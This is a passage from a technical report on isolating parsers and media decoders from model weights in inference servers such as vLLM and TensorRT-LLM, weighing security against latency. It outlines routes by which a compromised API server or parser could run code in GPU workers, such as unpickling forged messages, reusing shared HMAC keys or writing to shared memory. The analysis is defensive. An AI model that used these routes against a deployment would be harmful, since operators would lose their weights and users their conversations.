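The receiver makes the same calculation and rejects any message on the socket whose tag doesn't match. Anyone who doesn't know K, including another program on the same machine, can't produce a valid tag, and guessing a 32-byte key would mean searching 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

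A compromised parser has the key used to sign messages to the workers. In a TensorRT-LLM pull request on GitHub, the executor generates a random 32-byte key and passes it to its workers. The process that tokenizes text and prepares images also sends requests to the workers, so it needs the key to sign them. Attack code in that process can use the same key to sign a malicious message. The worker verifies the tag, unpickles the message, and runs the attacker's code in the process that holds the weights.

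Public-key signatures would fail in the same way. They verify who sent a message, but an attacker who controls the legitimate sender can sign messages with its key.

The key may also be readable from outside the process. NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.executor.utils* defines an environment variable for passing the key to a separately launched process. If the operator uses it, another process under the same account might be able to read the key from `/proc`.

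NVIDIA later fixed a related flaw in a way that also limits what a compromised sender can do. In May 2026 it disclosed two more unsafe uses of pickle in TensorRT-LLM, both in versions before 1.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) describes one in the server for MPI, a standard for passing messages between cooperating processes. The other, CVE-2026-24142, was in code that receives references to weights held by another process. Corgea, a security company, explains that NVIDIA restricted unpickling there to a list of approved types. The list first allowed everything in PyTorch's modules, but NVIDIA later narrowed it to the types the code needs.

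| What the receiver accepts | Outsider who can reach the socket | Compromised process that holds any key |
|---|---|---|
| Any pickled message | Can run code | Can run code |
| Any pickled message with a valid signature | Blocked | Can run code |
| Pickled messages with approved types only | Can use only those types | Can use only those types |
| Plain data with checked sizes | Can send false data | Can send false data |
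| Plain data with checked sizes and a signature | Blocked | Can send false data |

### What vLLM accepts at each step

vLLM's current engine uses a data-only format for the first step, from the API server to the engine core. Its messages are in msgpack, with a few additions for arrays. As of June 2026, vLLM's decoder recognizes a message type for raw bytes by default and rejects the two types that contain pickled objects. An operator can permit those by setting `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION`, which would give a compromised API server a direct way to run code in the engine core.

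Each array arrives with a number type, a shape and a block of bytes, and PyTorch rejects the array if the number of bytes doesn't match the type and shape. Suppose the API server sends a processed picture as 3 × 1,000 × 1,000 two-byte numbers, or 6 million bytes. If an attacker sends the same bytes but declares a shape of 3 × 10,000 × 10,000, the array would need 600 million bytes, so the decoder raises an error. The format doesn't support sparse arrays, which caused three of vLLM's published flaws.

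The decoder could be stricter. It sets no maximum array size, and when it rebuilds a picture's data, it calls whichever method the message specifies. It can only call methods of one class, but a fixed list of allowed method names would be safer. vLLM can also send arrays through a side channel built on a PyTorch multiprocessing queue. Python's multiprocessing queues use pickle, so an operator who wants a data-only boundary should leave that channel off.

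The second step, from the engine core to the workers, is much weaker. vLLM's queue code pickles every message, whether it travels through shared memory on one machine or over TCP to another. The setting that blocks pickle in the first step has no effect here, as an automated reviewer pointed out in a comment on *Fix message queue initialization order for cross-node DP* (jianzs, 2026). OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) had already described a critical flaw in the same receiving function in version 0.6.2.

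This matters most for grammar engines. On a server with several GPUs, the workers receive only masks from the engine core, but those masks travel through the pickled queue. An attacker who used a memory error in XGrammar to run code in the engine core could put a malicious object in the queue and run code in every worker. The "mp" setting on a single GPU has the same weakness. It still protects the process holding the weights from a stray memory error, but not from an attacker who fully controls the engine core.

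An attacker in the API server may not need to take over the engine core first. Shared memory on Linux has an owner and permissions, like a file, so another process under the same account can normally open it. Local ZeroMQ sockets also rely on file permissions for access control, according to Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels*. If all the processes run under one account, the API server might be able to write directly to the workers' queue and bypass the safer format used in the first step.

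vLLM's *Shared Memory IPC Caching* (2025) describes a cache for pictures and other media that the API server writes to and each worker reads from, bypassing the engine core. The project built it for speed, and operators have to turn it on. In version 0.15.0, the workers unpickled a small description of each stored item before reading the item, so a compromised API server could have run code in the workers by changing that description.

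By November 2026, vLLM had added an HMAC to this cache, with the same limitation as NVIDIA's. The HMAC stops a client from making the server read the wrong part of the cache. It covers an item's name, position and number but not its contents. The secret key is stored at the start of the shared memory, where the API server can read it. An operator who wants to use this cache should check that the installed version no longer unpickles anything in the workers.

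### Conditions for an effective boundary

A boundary around the weights has to close every route to them, because an attacker needs only one. The weights can still be exposed if the parser runs under its own account but the next process unpickles its messages, or if the message format is safe but the parser can read the weight files. The operator can check each condition by running commands as the parser's account from inside its sandbox.

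| Condition | Attempt that should fail |
|---|---|
| The parser can't inspect the processes that hold the weights | Reading a worker's environment or attaching a debugger to it |
| The parser can't read the weight files or credentials that fetch them | Opening a weight file; requesting the machine's cloud credentials |
| The parser can't write files that the model's side later loads | Creating a file in each cache directory |
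| The parser has no GPU access | Opening a GPU device |
| The parser can use only its own channel | Connecting to PyTorch's ports or the engine's control endpoints; opening the workers' shared memory |
| Every message on the way to the weights is plain data with checked sizes | Sending a pickled object, or an array whose shape doesn't match its length |
| The channel has no command that copies or changes the weights | Asking the engine to save its state or load an adapter |

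Closing off access to the weight files and credentials should come first, because those routes require the least skill. Checking the message format for pickled objects comes next, and the check has to cover every step on the way to the weights. In vLLM, the first step would pass but the second would fail.

An ordinary vLLM server can't easily meet these conditions because its API server and workers start from one command and run under the same account. A restricted process that only decodes images can meet them, since it needs only compressed bytes and a way to return pixels. A render server can also meet them if it runs under its own account without weight files and a proxy blocks the engine's control endpoints. A parser with access to the engine's Ray cluster can't meet them, whatever else the operator does, because Ray would run the parser's code on the machines that hold the weights.

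### What a good boundary leaves exposed

If the parser and the weights share a machine, a kernel flaw like the one on the Pixel 9 would still let an attacker bypass these restrictions. Even with the parser on a separate machine, the attacker could look for engine flaws that valid messages trigger.

An attacker in the API server can also read every user's prompts and answers without reaching the weights. They can change answers too, including the tool calls that an app will carry out. Losing control of conversations is probably worse than losing the weights for an operator running an openly published model, since anyone can download those weights. Such an operator gains more from separating users than from protecting the model. vLLM's guide says that the server doesn't isolate customers who share it, and recommends a separate instance for each customer who needs isolation.

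An attacker who has compromised the API server can also query the model freely and train another model to imitate its answers. This is slower than stealing the weights and produces an imperfect copy, but it doesn't require access to them.

If the boundary fails, the size of the weights gives the operator one more defence. Copying 810 gigabytes of weights over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second would take 18 hours, long enough for a monitoring system to detect the traffic. The limit has to apply outside the server, for example at a network switch, or the attacker may be able to remove it. The defence works only for large models, since 16 gigabytes of weights would take about 21 minutes to copy over the same connection.

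## What the boundary costs in latency

For tokenizers and image decoders, a boundary usually adds a few milliseconds per request, which is small compared with the time a large model takes to start answering. vLLM became faster after its developers moved text and media handling into a separate process. Latency is harder to keep low for grammar engines and streamed answers because they can cross the boundary at every token.

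### What adds the delay

A boundary can add delay in four ways. The operating system may have to start a process. The two sides have to copy data and usually encode it for transfer. Each side then waits for the other, and waking a sleeping process takes time. A sandbox can also slow the parser's own system calls.

The number of crossings matters as much as the cost of each one:

added delay = cost per request + (tokens in the answer × cost per token)

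Suppose a sandboxed image decoder adds 3 ms per request and a separate grammar process adds 0.05 ms per token. A 500-token answer then finishes 3 + 25 = 28 ms later. If the model takes 5 ms per token, generating the answer takes 2.5 seconds, so the user waits about 1% longer. If the grammar process instead added 1 ms per token, it would delay the answer by half a second.

The delay from starting processes is the easiest to avoid. If loading Python and an image library takes 200 ms, a server that does so for every picture adds a noticeable delay. A template process with the library already loaded might instead copy itself in about 1 ms. Waking a process might take 20 microseconds if a processor core is free, but far longer if every core is busy. These values are illustrative, and an operator would need to measure them on the actual machine.

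### Prompts, pictures and embeddings

The table's figures are based on assumed speeds of 10 GB/s for memory copies and 25 Gbit/s (about 3.1 GB/s) for the network. They exclude encoding, queueing and the network's round-trip time.

| Data | Size | One copy in memory | Network transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 token numbers, 4 bytes each | 40 KB | 0.004 ms | 0.013 ms |
| 1,024 × 1,024 picture, one byte per colour | 3.1 MB | 0.3 ms | 1.0 ms |
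| The same picture as 32-bit values | 12.6 MB | 1.3 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 4,000 × 3,000 receipt photograph, one byte per colour | 36 MB | 3.6 ms | 11.5 ms |
| Embeddings of the smaller picture | 42 MB | 4.2 ms | 13.4 ms |
| Grammar masks for 256 requests, one step | 4.1 MB | 0.4 ms | 1.3 ms |

Moving text takes little time. In *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving*, Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026) measured median times to first token of 263 to 353 ms, even for prompts of only 2,000 tokens, on a busy H100 GPU running a 32-billion-parameter model. A network round trip of 0.2 ms would take longer than the transfer, but a user wouldn't notice either delay.

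Pictures add more latency, and how much depends on the number format. A decoder that returns one byte per colour sends a quarter as much data as one that returns 32-bit values, and the server can convert the pixels afterwards. Across a network, the limit may be capacity rather than delay. A 25 Gbit/s link can carry about 250 of the 12.6 MB pictures a second, or nearly 1,000 at one byte per colour.

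Sending embeddings instead of pixels can increase traffic. According to Red Hat, the vision model Pixtral turns one 1,024 by 1,024 picture into 4,096 embeddings. If each contains 5,120 two-byte numbers, they take up 42 MB, more than 13 times the size of the raw pixels at one byte per color channel. An operator who moves the vision encoder to another machine therefore needs a fast link, even though the language model's machine has less work to do.

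In practice, the boundary can add much more latency than a single copy would. In 2025, vLLM tested its shared-memory cache with a vision model on four A100 GPUs. The largest picture the model accepts is about 9 MB, which should take roughly 1 ms to copy. But vLLM normally sent pictures through sockets from the API server to the engine core and then to each worker. With the cache, the API server writes each picture once and the workers read it directly.

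Mean time to first token fell from 3,899 to 3,491 ms (10.5%) for new images, and from 790 to 471 ms (40.5%) for requests whose images and earlier computations were already cached. vLLM attributes the savings to fewer repeated transfers and less queuing. The original design was slow because it moved the same data several times, which a sandboxed decoder doesn't have to do.

The fastest channel is not necessarily the safest. In vLLM 0.15.0, this shared-memory cache gave a compromised API server a way to run code in the workers. A channel that carries only a fixed header and pixels could keep most of the speed without that danger. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo also uses shared memory by default to pass processed media from its frontend to a worker on the same machine, and NVIDIA's NIXL library can transfer the data between machines.

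### Grammar masks at every token

Copying one request's 16 KB mask takes less than 2 microseconds, and copying the masks for 256 requests takes 0.4 ms. In January 2025, the vLLM project reported that a step could take as little as 5 ms for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 GPU. Copying the 256 masks would take 8% of that time, and sending them over the network would take 26%, before counting the round trip.

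Speculative decoding with three guessed tokens quadruples the traffic to about 16 MB, which takes 1.6 ms to copy. Each step can also produce several tokens, so the copy time is divided among them.

A well-designed server can hide much of this delay. The server applies the mask only after the model has scored the possible next tokens, so the grammar process can prepare it while the GPU works. The boundary delays the answer only if masking and communication together take longer than the GPU's calculation.

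For example, llguidance's developers report about 50 microseconds per mask. At that speed, 256 masks take 12.8 ms on one processor core, or 1.6 ms spread evenly over eight. Copying the masks brings the eight-core total to 2 ms, well within a 5 ms step. At the slower speeds that Li and colleagues measured for some tool-calling formats, masking would overrun the step even without a boundary.

Faster models leave less time for crossing the boundary. In October and November 2026, vLLM announced speeds of about 500 tokens a second for a single request to the model Flint on one GPU, and 387 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware, or about 2 and 2.6 ms per token. Each decoding step may take longer than that, because speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step and large batches take longer than a single request.

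For one request, a 50-microsecond mask and two 20-microsecond wake-ups take 0.09 ms, less than 5% of a 2 ms step. A separate grammar process on the same machine therefore looks fast enough for small batches. For large batches, the operator should measure the delay with real schemas. Putting the grammar process on another machine is harder to justify, since a busy network could delay every token.

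Shared memory could remove the extra copy. The grammar process would write its masks into a region that the server already reads when it transfers them to the GPU. A compromised grammar process could change a mask at the last moment, but this would help an attacker little, because the process already chooses the mask's bits.

### Why vLLM split its processes

vLLM's developers originally ran the API server and the inference engine in one process. Python's global interpreter lock, known as the GIL, normally lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time. Handling requests could therefore delay the code that kept the GPU busy. vLLM's account of version 0.6.0 gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that produced a token every 13 ms. The server had to send each user about 76 pieces of text a second, and it might have hundreds of users.

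vLLM 0.6.0 put the API server in its own process and connected it to the engine with ZeroMQ. The V1 engine, announced in January 2025, moved more text and media processing out of the loop that schedules and runs the model. According to Red Hat, converting an image into numbers often stalled the GPU in the older V0 engine. In V1, one process could prepare the next image while another ran the model.

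V0 also kept its scheduler in the same process as the first GPU worker to reduce communication between processes. V1 stores each request's state in the workers and sends only the changes at each step, which made it practical to separate the two. On one GPU, vLLM's default still avoids that communication. The "mp" setting reintroduces it, and an operator can measure the added latency by running the same load with both settings.

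The published comparisons of V1 with V0 are now history, but they show how large the gains were.

| Published | Test | Gain in throughput over V0 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, vLLM | Llama text models | Up to 1.7 times as high |
| February 2025, Red Hat | Molmo-72B vision model on four H100s, no caching | About 40% |
| April 2025, Red Hat | Text models on H100s, long answers, prefix caching off | Up to 24% |

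In Red Hat's April test, vLLM 0.8.1 also had shorter delays than 0.7.3 for the slowest requests, and fewer sudden spikes under load. V1 changed the scheduler, the caches and the way it prepared inputs as well, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the process boundary. But they show that a boundary can save more time than it adds when it lets the CPU and the GPU work at the same time.

Sandboxing the image decoder could bring a similar but smaller benefit. A large image would no longer delay other work in the API server, but vLLM already uses several threads for media, and image libraries often release the GIL while decoding.

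### Processes need enough processor cores

More processes help only if they have processor cores to run on. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM 0.21.0 with four or eight GPUs and varied the number of cores. They sent a steady load of requests, some with prompts of up to 114,000 tokens, and timed a separate request with a 2,800-token prompt.

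vLLM needs at least two more processes than it has GPUs. When Chung and colleagues gave it one core fewer than that, some requests timed out after 200 seconds. Among the configurations that did finish, moving to a generous number of cores made the first token arrive between 1.47 and 7.11 times as fast. Even with one core for every engine process, the time to first token averaged 2.63 times the value with plenty of cores, because the tokenizer's threads were still competing with the engine.

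When several GPUs share a model, a delay in one process could hold up all of them, because they repeatedly exchange results and each has to wait for the slowest. If the operating system is late to run one worker process, the other GPUs sit idle even though their own processes are ready.

Chung and colleagues also timed the shared-memory queue that carries instructions from vLLM's engine core to its workers. They added up the processor time for scheduling, writing to the queue and reading from it, but not the model's own calculations. The total averaged about 2 to 16 ms per step without load and 46 to 73 ms under load. The 99th percentiles of the three parts added up to between 0.54 and 1.70 seconds, and the workers' reads made up at least 91% of that.

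Those figures overstate the delay from the queue itself, because a read includes the time a worker spends waiting for the next instruction. Typical steps also stayed much closer to the unloaded values. But the long delays were real, and more cores cut them only by about half. The engine core can't write another message until every worker has read the previous one.

Chung and colleagues inspected the code of SGLang 0.5.16 and TensorRT-LLM 1.3.0 and found the same pattern of one sender and many readers at every step. They didn't time those queues, so the figures apply only to vLLM.

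These rare long delays matter more than the average for a separate grammar process. If it doesn't get a core when it needs one, every request in the batch may wait for its masks, so the operator should reserve cores for it. vLLM's processes check their queue continuously instead of sleeping, which saves wake-up time but uses processor time. An image decoder that is often idle should sleep, since adding a few microseconds per picture is better than occupying a core.

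The extra cores are cheap compared with GPUs. Chung and colleagues estimate that adding 16 virtual cores to a cloud machine with eight H100s would raise its price of $55.04 an hour by about $0.80, or 1.5%. Moving the tokenizer to another machine, a stronger boundary, might also reduce latency because its threads would no longer compete with the engine.

### Long prompts and the pull towards the GPU

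Agents resend a long conversation each time they call a model. Prefix caching lets the engine reuse its earlier calculations for the unchanged part, but the server usually has to tokenize the whole text first. Siavashi and colleagues measured how much of the time to first token went to tokenizing in vLLM 0.27, running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100. The share was 2% for a new 130,000-token prompt, and it rose to 67% when the engine could reuse its calculations for most of the prompt.

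Sending tokens to another machine takes far less time than producing them. Dynamo's default tokenizer took 235 ms to process a 121,000-token prompt. The resulting token IDs take up 484 KB and need about 0.15 ms to cross a 25 Gbit/s link. An operator who moves the tokenizer to another machine and also switches to a faster one could therefore end up with much lower latency.

Siavashi and colleagues also tested how many requests one Dynamo frontend could handle while keeping the time to first token below two seconds for 99% of requests. They simulated the GPUs, so the test measures only the frontend's capacity.

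| Tokenizer | Where it ran | 121,000-token requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo's default | Frontend process | 18.5 |
| TokTier | Separate process, through a local socket | 111 |
| gigatoken | Frontend process | 296 |
| GraphTok | GPU, called from the frontend | 518 |

TokTier handled six times as many requests as Dynamo's default even though every prompt crossed a process boundary. This shows that the choice of tokenizer can matter much more than the socket's overhead, although the comparison doesn't isolate that overhead because the tokenizers use different methods. But when 128 coding agents were using the same processors, TokTier served only 66% of the requests, and those that succeeded had a median time to first token of 3.3 seconds, compared with 662 ms for Dynamo's default and 33 ms for gigatoken.

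GraphTok, by Siavashi and colleagues, was the fastest. It runs the tokenizer as GPU code and can share a GPU with the model, which showed no measurable slowdown in tests. But sharing the GPU weakens the security boundary, because a process that handles hostile text would need access to the GPU that holds the weights, and a flaw in the GPU driver could then expose them.

Most operators give up little by avoiding this. With a single vLLM engine, the median time to first token was only 3% to 18% lower with GraphTok than with gigatoken, which runs on the CPU. The difference is larger for a frontend that feeds dozens of GPUs, though such an operator could also run several frontends. At very high loads, GraphTok was no longer the bottleneck, because the frontend spent its time reading huge requests, applying templates and forwarding token IDs.

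### Gateways and separate encoders

Some developers now present a separate parsing layer as a way to use GPUs better. PyTorch's *SMG* describes Shepherd Model Gateway, a Rust program that takes over tokenizing, image preparation, tool-call parsing and other text work from SGLang and vLLM. Its developers had found that Python's global interpreter lock made tokenizing and detokenizing a bottleneck in production. The gateway sends tokens and prepared image data to the engine through gRPC, which exchanges compact binary messages.

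The gateway's developers compared gRPC with ordinary HTTP in 1,082 pairs of tests on H100 GPUs. They found no clear difference with one request at a time, but with 256 at once, gRPC gave about 8% more throughput. For prompts of 7,800 tokens, the average gain was 12.2%. In the most extreme case, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B produced 1,150 tokens a second with gRPC and 327 with HTTP.

The developers attribute that last result to the overhead of encoding text for HTTP. Encoding alone is a surprising explanation, because 7,800 token numbers are only about 50 KB as text. The gRPC design also moves tokenizing out of the engine, so the comparison may reflect that too. Both sides used the gateway, so the comparison doesn't measure how much latency adding one causes.

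Rewriting the front end can reduce latency without moving it to another machine. chunfangamd (2026) explains in *Enable Rust frontend (VLLM_USE_RUST_FRONTEND=1)* that vLLM's Rust frontend shortens the time to first token because it uses less processor time per request. The Rust frontend should not affect throughput or the time per output token, because it does not change the model's calculations.

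Separate vision encoders can also improve speed. LMSYS's *EPD Disaggregation* (2026) describes adding encoder servers to SGLang to reduce the time to first token when requests contain several images. The servers can divide the images and process them in parallel, which can save more time than transferring the embeddings takes.

LMSYS's *Heterogeneous CPU + GPU EPD Disaggregation to Boost VLM Serving* (2026), a later test of moving image encoding from GPUs to ordinary processors, reports improvements in time to first token, time per output token and throughput under load. This suits a security boundary well, because the encoder can run on a machine without a GPU, separate from the weights. But the post suggests using the spare processor in a cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others. If that machine also holds the weights, serving is faster but the encoder and the weights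 still share a machine.

### The cost of streaming through derender

vLLM's render server is cheap to use for a complete answer, since it converts the token numbers back to text in one call. A streamed answer can be very expensive. If the operator has configured a tool-call or reasoning parser, vLLM requires the caller to resend the full prompt, the original request and all earlier output tokens with every new chunk. The server can't save the parser's internal state between calls, so it builds a new parser each time and replays the answer from the beginning.

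In this example, a 100,000-token prompt produces a 1,000-token answer, streamed one token per chunk. We assume that each token ID takes six bytes as text, including the comma, and that the original request contains about four bytes of text per prompt token.

| Data | Calculation | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt's token numbers | 100,000 × 6 bytes × 1,000 calls | 600 MB |
| Original request | 400 KB × 1,000 calls | 400 MB |
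| Output history, in both directions | About 500,000 entries × 8 bytes × 2 | 8 MB |

The caller sends about a gigabyte to produce roughly 4 KB of text. The eight bytes in the last row include two for a list of chunk lengths sent with the history. The history is small here, but it grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long would need about 100 times as much history.

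One call carries about 1 MB, which takes 0.3 ms to cross a 25 Gbit/s link. A model that produces a token every 5 ms needs 200 calls a second, or 200 MB/s for each user, so about 15 such users would fill the link. The render server also has to decode all the JSON in each call before it can convert the new token.

The parsing work grows even faster. The first chunk needs one parser call, the second needs two, and the thousandth needs 1,000:

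1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 calls

Some parsers also reread all the accumulated text on every call. For these, the total work grows with the cube of the answer's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The 1,000-token answer would require reading about 167 million tokens. The parser also scans the prompt once per chunk to check whether the model is still reasoning, which adds another 100 million tokens. By default, the render server gives this work to a single worker.

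vLLM describes this as a deliberately minimal first version. Without a tool-call or reasoning parser, the caller sends only a small, fixed amount of history, so plain text streams cheaply.

Keeping the state on the render server would avoid most of the traffic. The caller would send the prompt and request once, about 1 MB in total, and then send each new token with a session number. The parser would process each chunk once, in 1,000 calls total. Shepherd Model Gateway already parses tokens as they stream in.

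Stored sessions have disadvantages too. All calls for an answer would have to reach the same server, and a restart would interrupt unfinished answers. Replacing the server between calls to remove an attacker would also lose active conversations. Ending each session with its answer and replacing servers after a fixed time would limit this problem. The stateless design may still be good enough for short answers or long intervals between chunks.

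### Sandbox overheads measured in other software

The latency added by the sandbox itself is less certain, because there appear to be no published measurements of restricted media decoders in inference servers. The available figures come from other software, and many are several years old.

A system-call filter should slow an image decoder very little. If the filter adds 0.2 microseconds to each call and the decoder makes 1,000 calls, decoding takes 0.2 ms longer. A decoder that receives its file through a socket and works in memory may make far fewer calls. Code that constantly opens small files would be slowed more.

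WebAssembly slows the calculations themselves. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda, Powers and colleagues ran a standard set of processor benchmarks in two browsers. The WebAssembly versions took 45% longer on average in Firefox and 55% longer in Chrome than ordinary compiled programs. With that slowdown, a picture that normally takes 20 ms to decode would take about 30 ms. Compilers have changed since then, and RLBox compiles libraries before they run, so its overhead could be quite different.

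gVisor's cost depends heavily on what a program does. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, while opening certain files took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since redesigned parts of it, including its file handling. An image decoder that loads its libraries once and then works in memory would avoid most of the file cost. A Python program that started afresh for each picture would open many files and pay it repeatedly.

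Most of the delay from using a small virtual machine comes from starting it. In 2020, Agache, Brooker and colleagues reported in *Firecracker* that Amazon's virtual machine monitor could begin running an application within 125 ms, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead per machine. Adding 125 ms to every picture would be noticeable in a chat app. An operator can move this delay out of the user's request by starting machines in advance and discarding each one after a single picture. At 100 pictures a second, about 13 machines would be starting at any moment, so the operator would need spare processor cores to start them.
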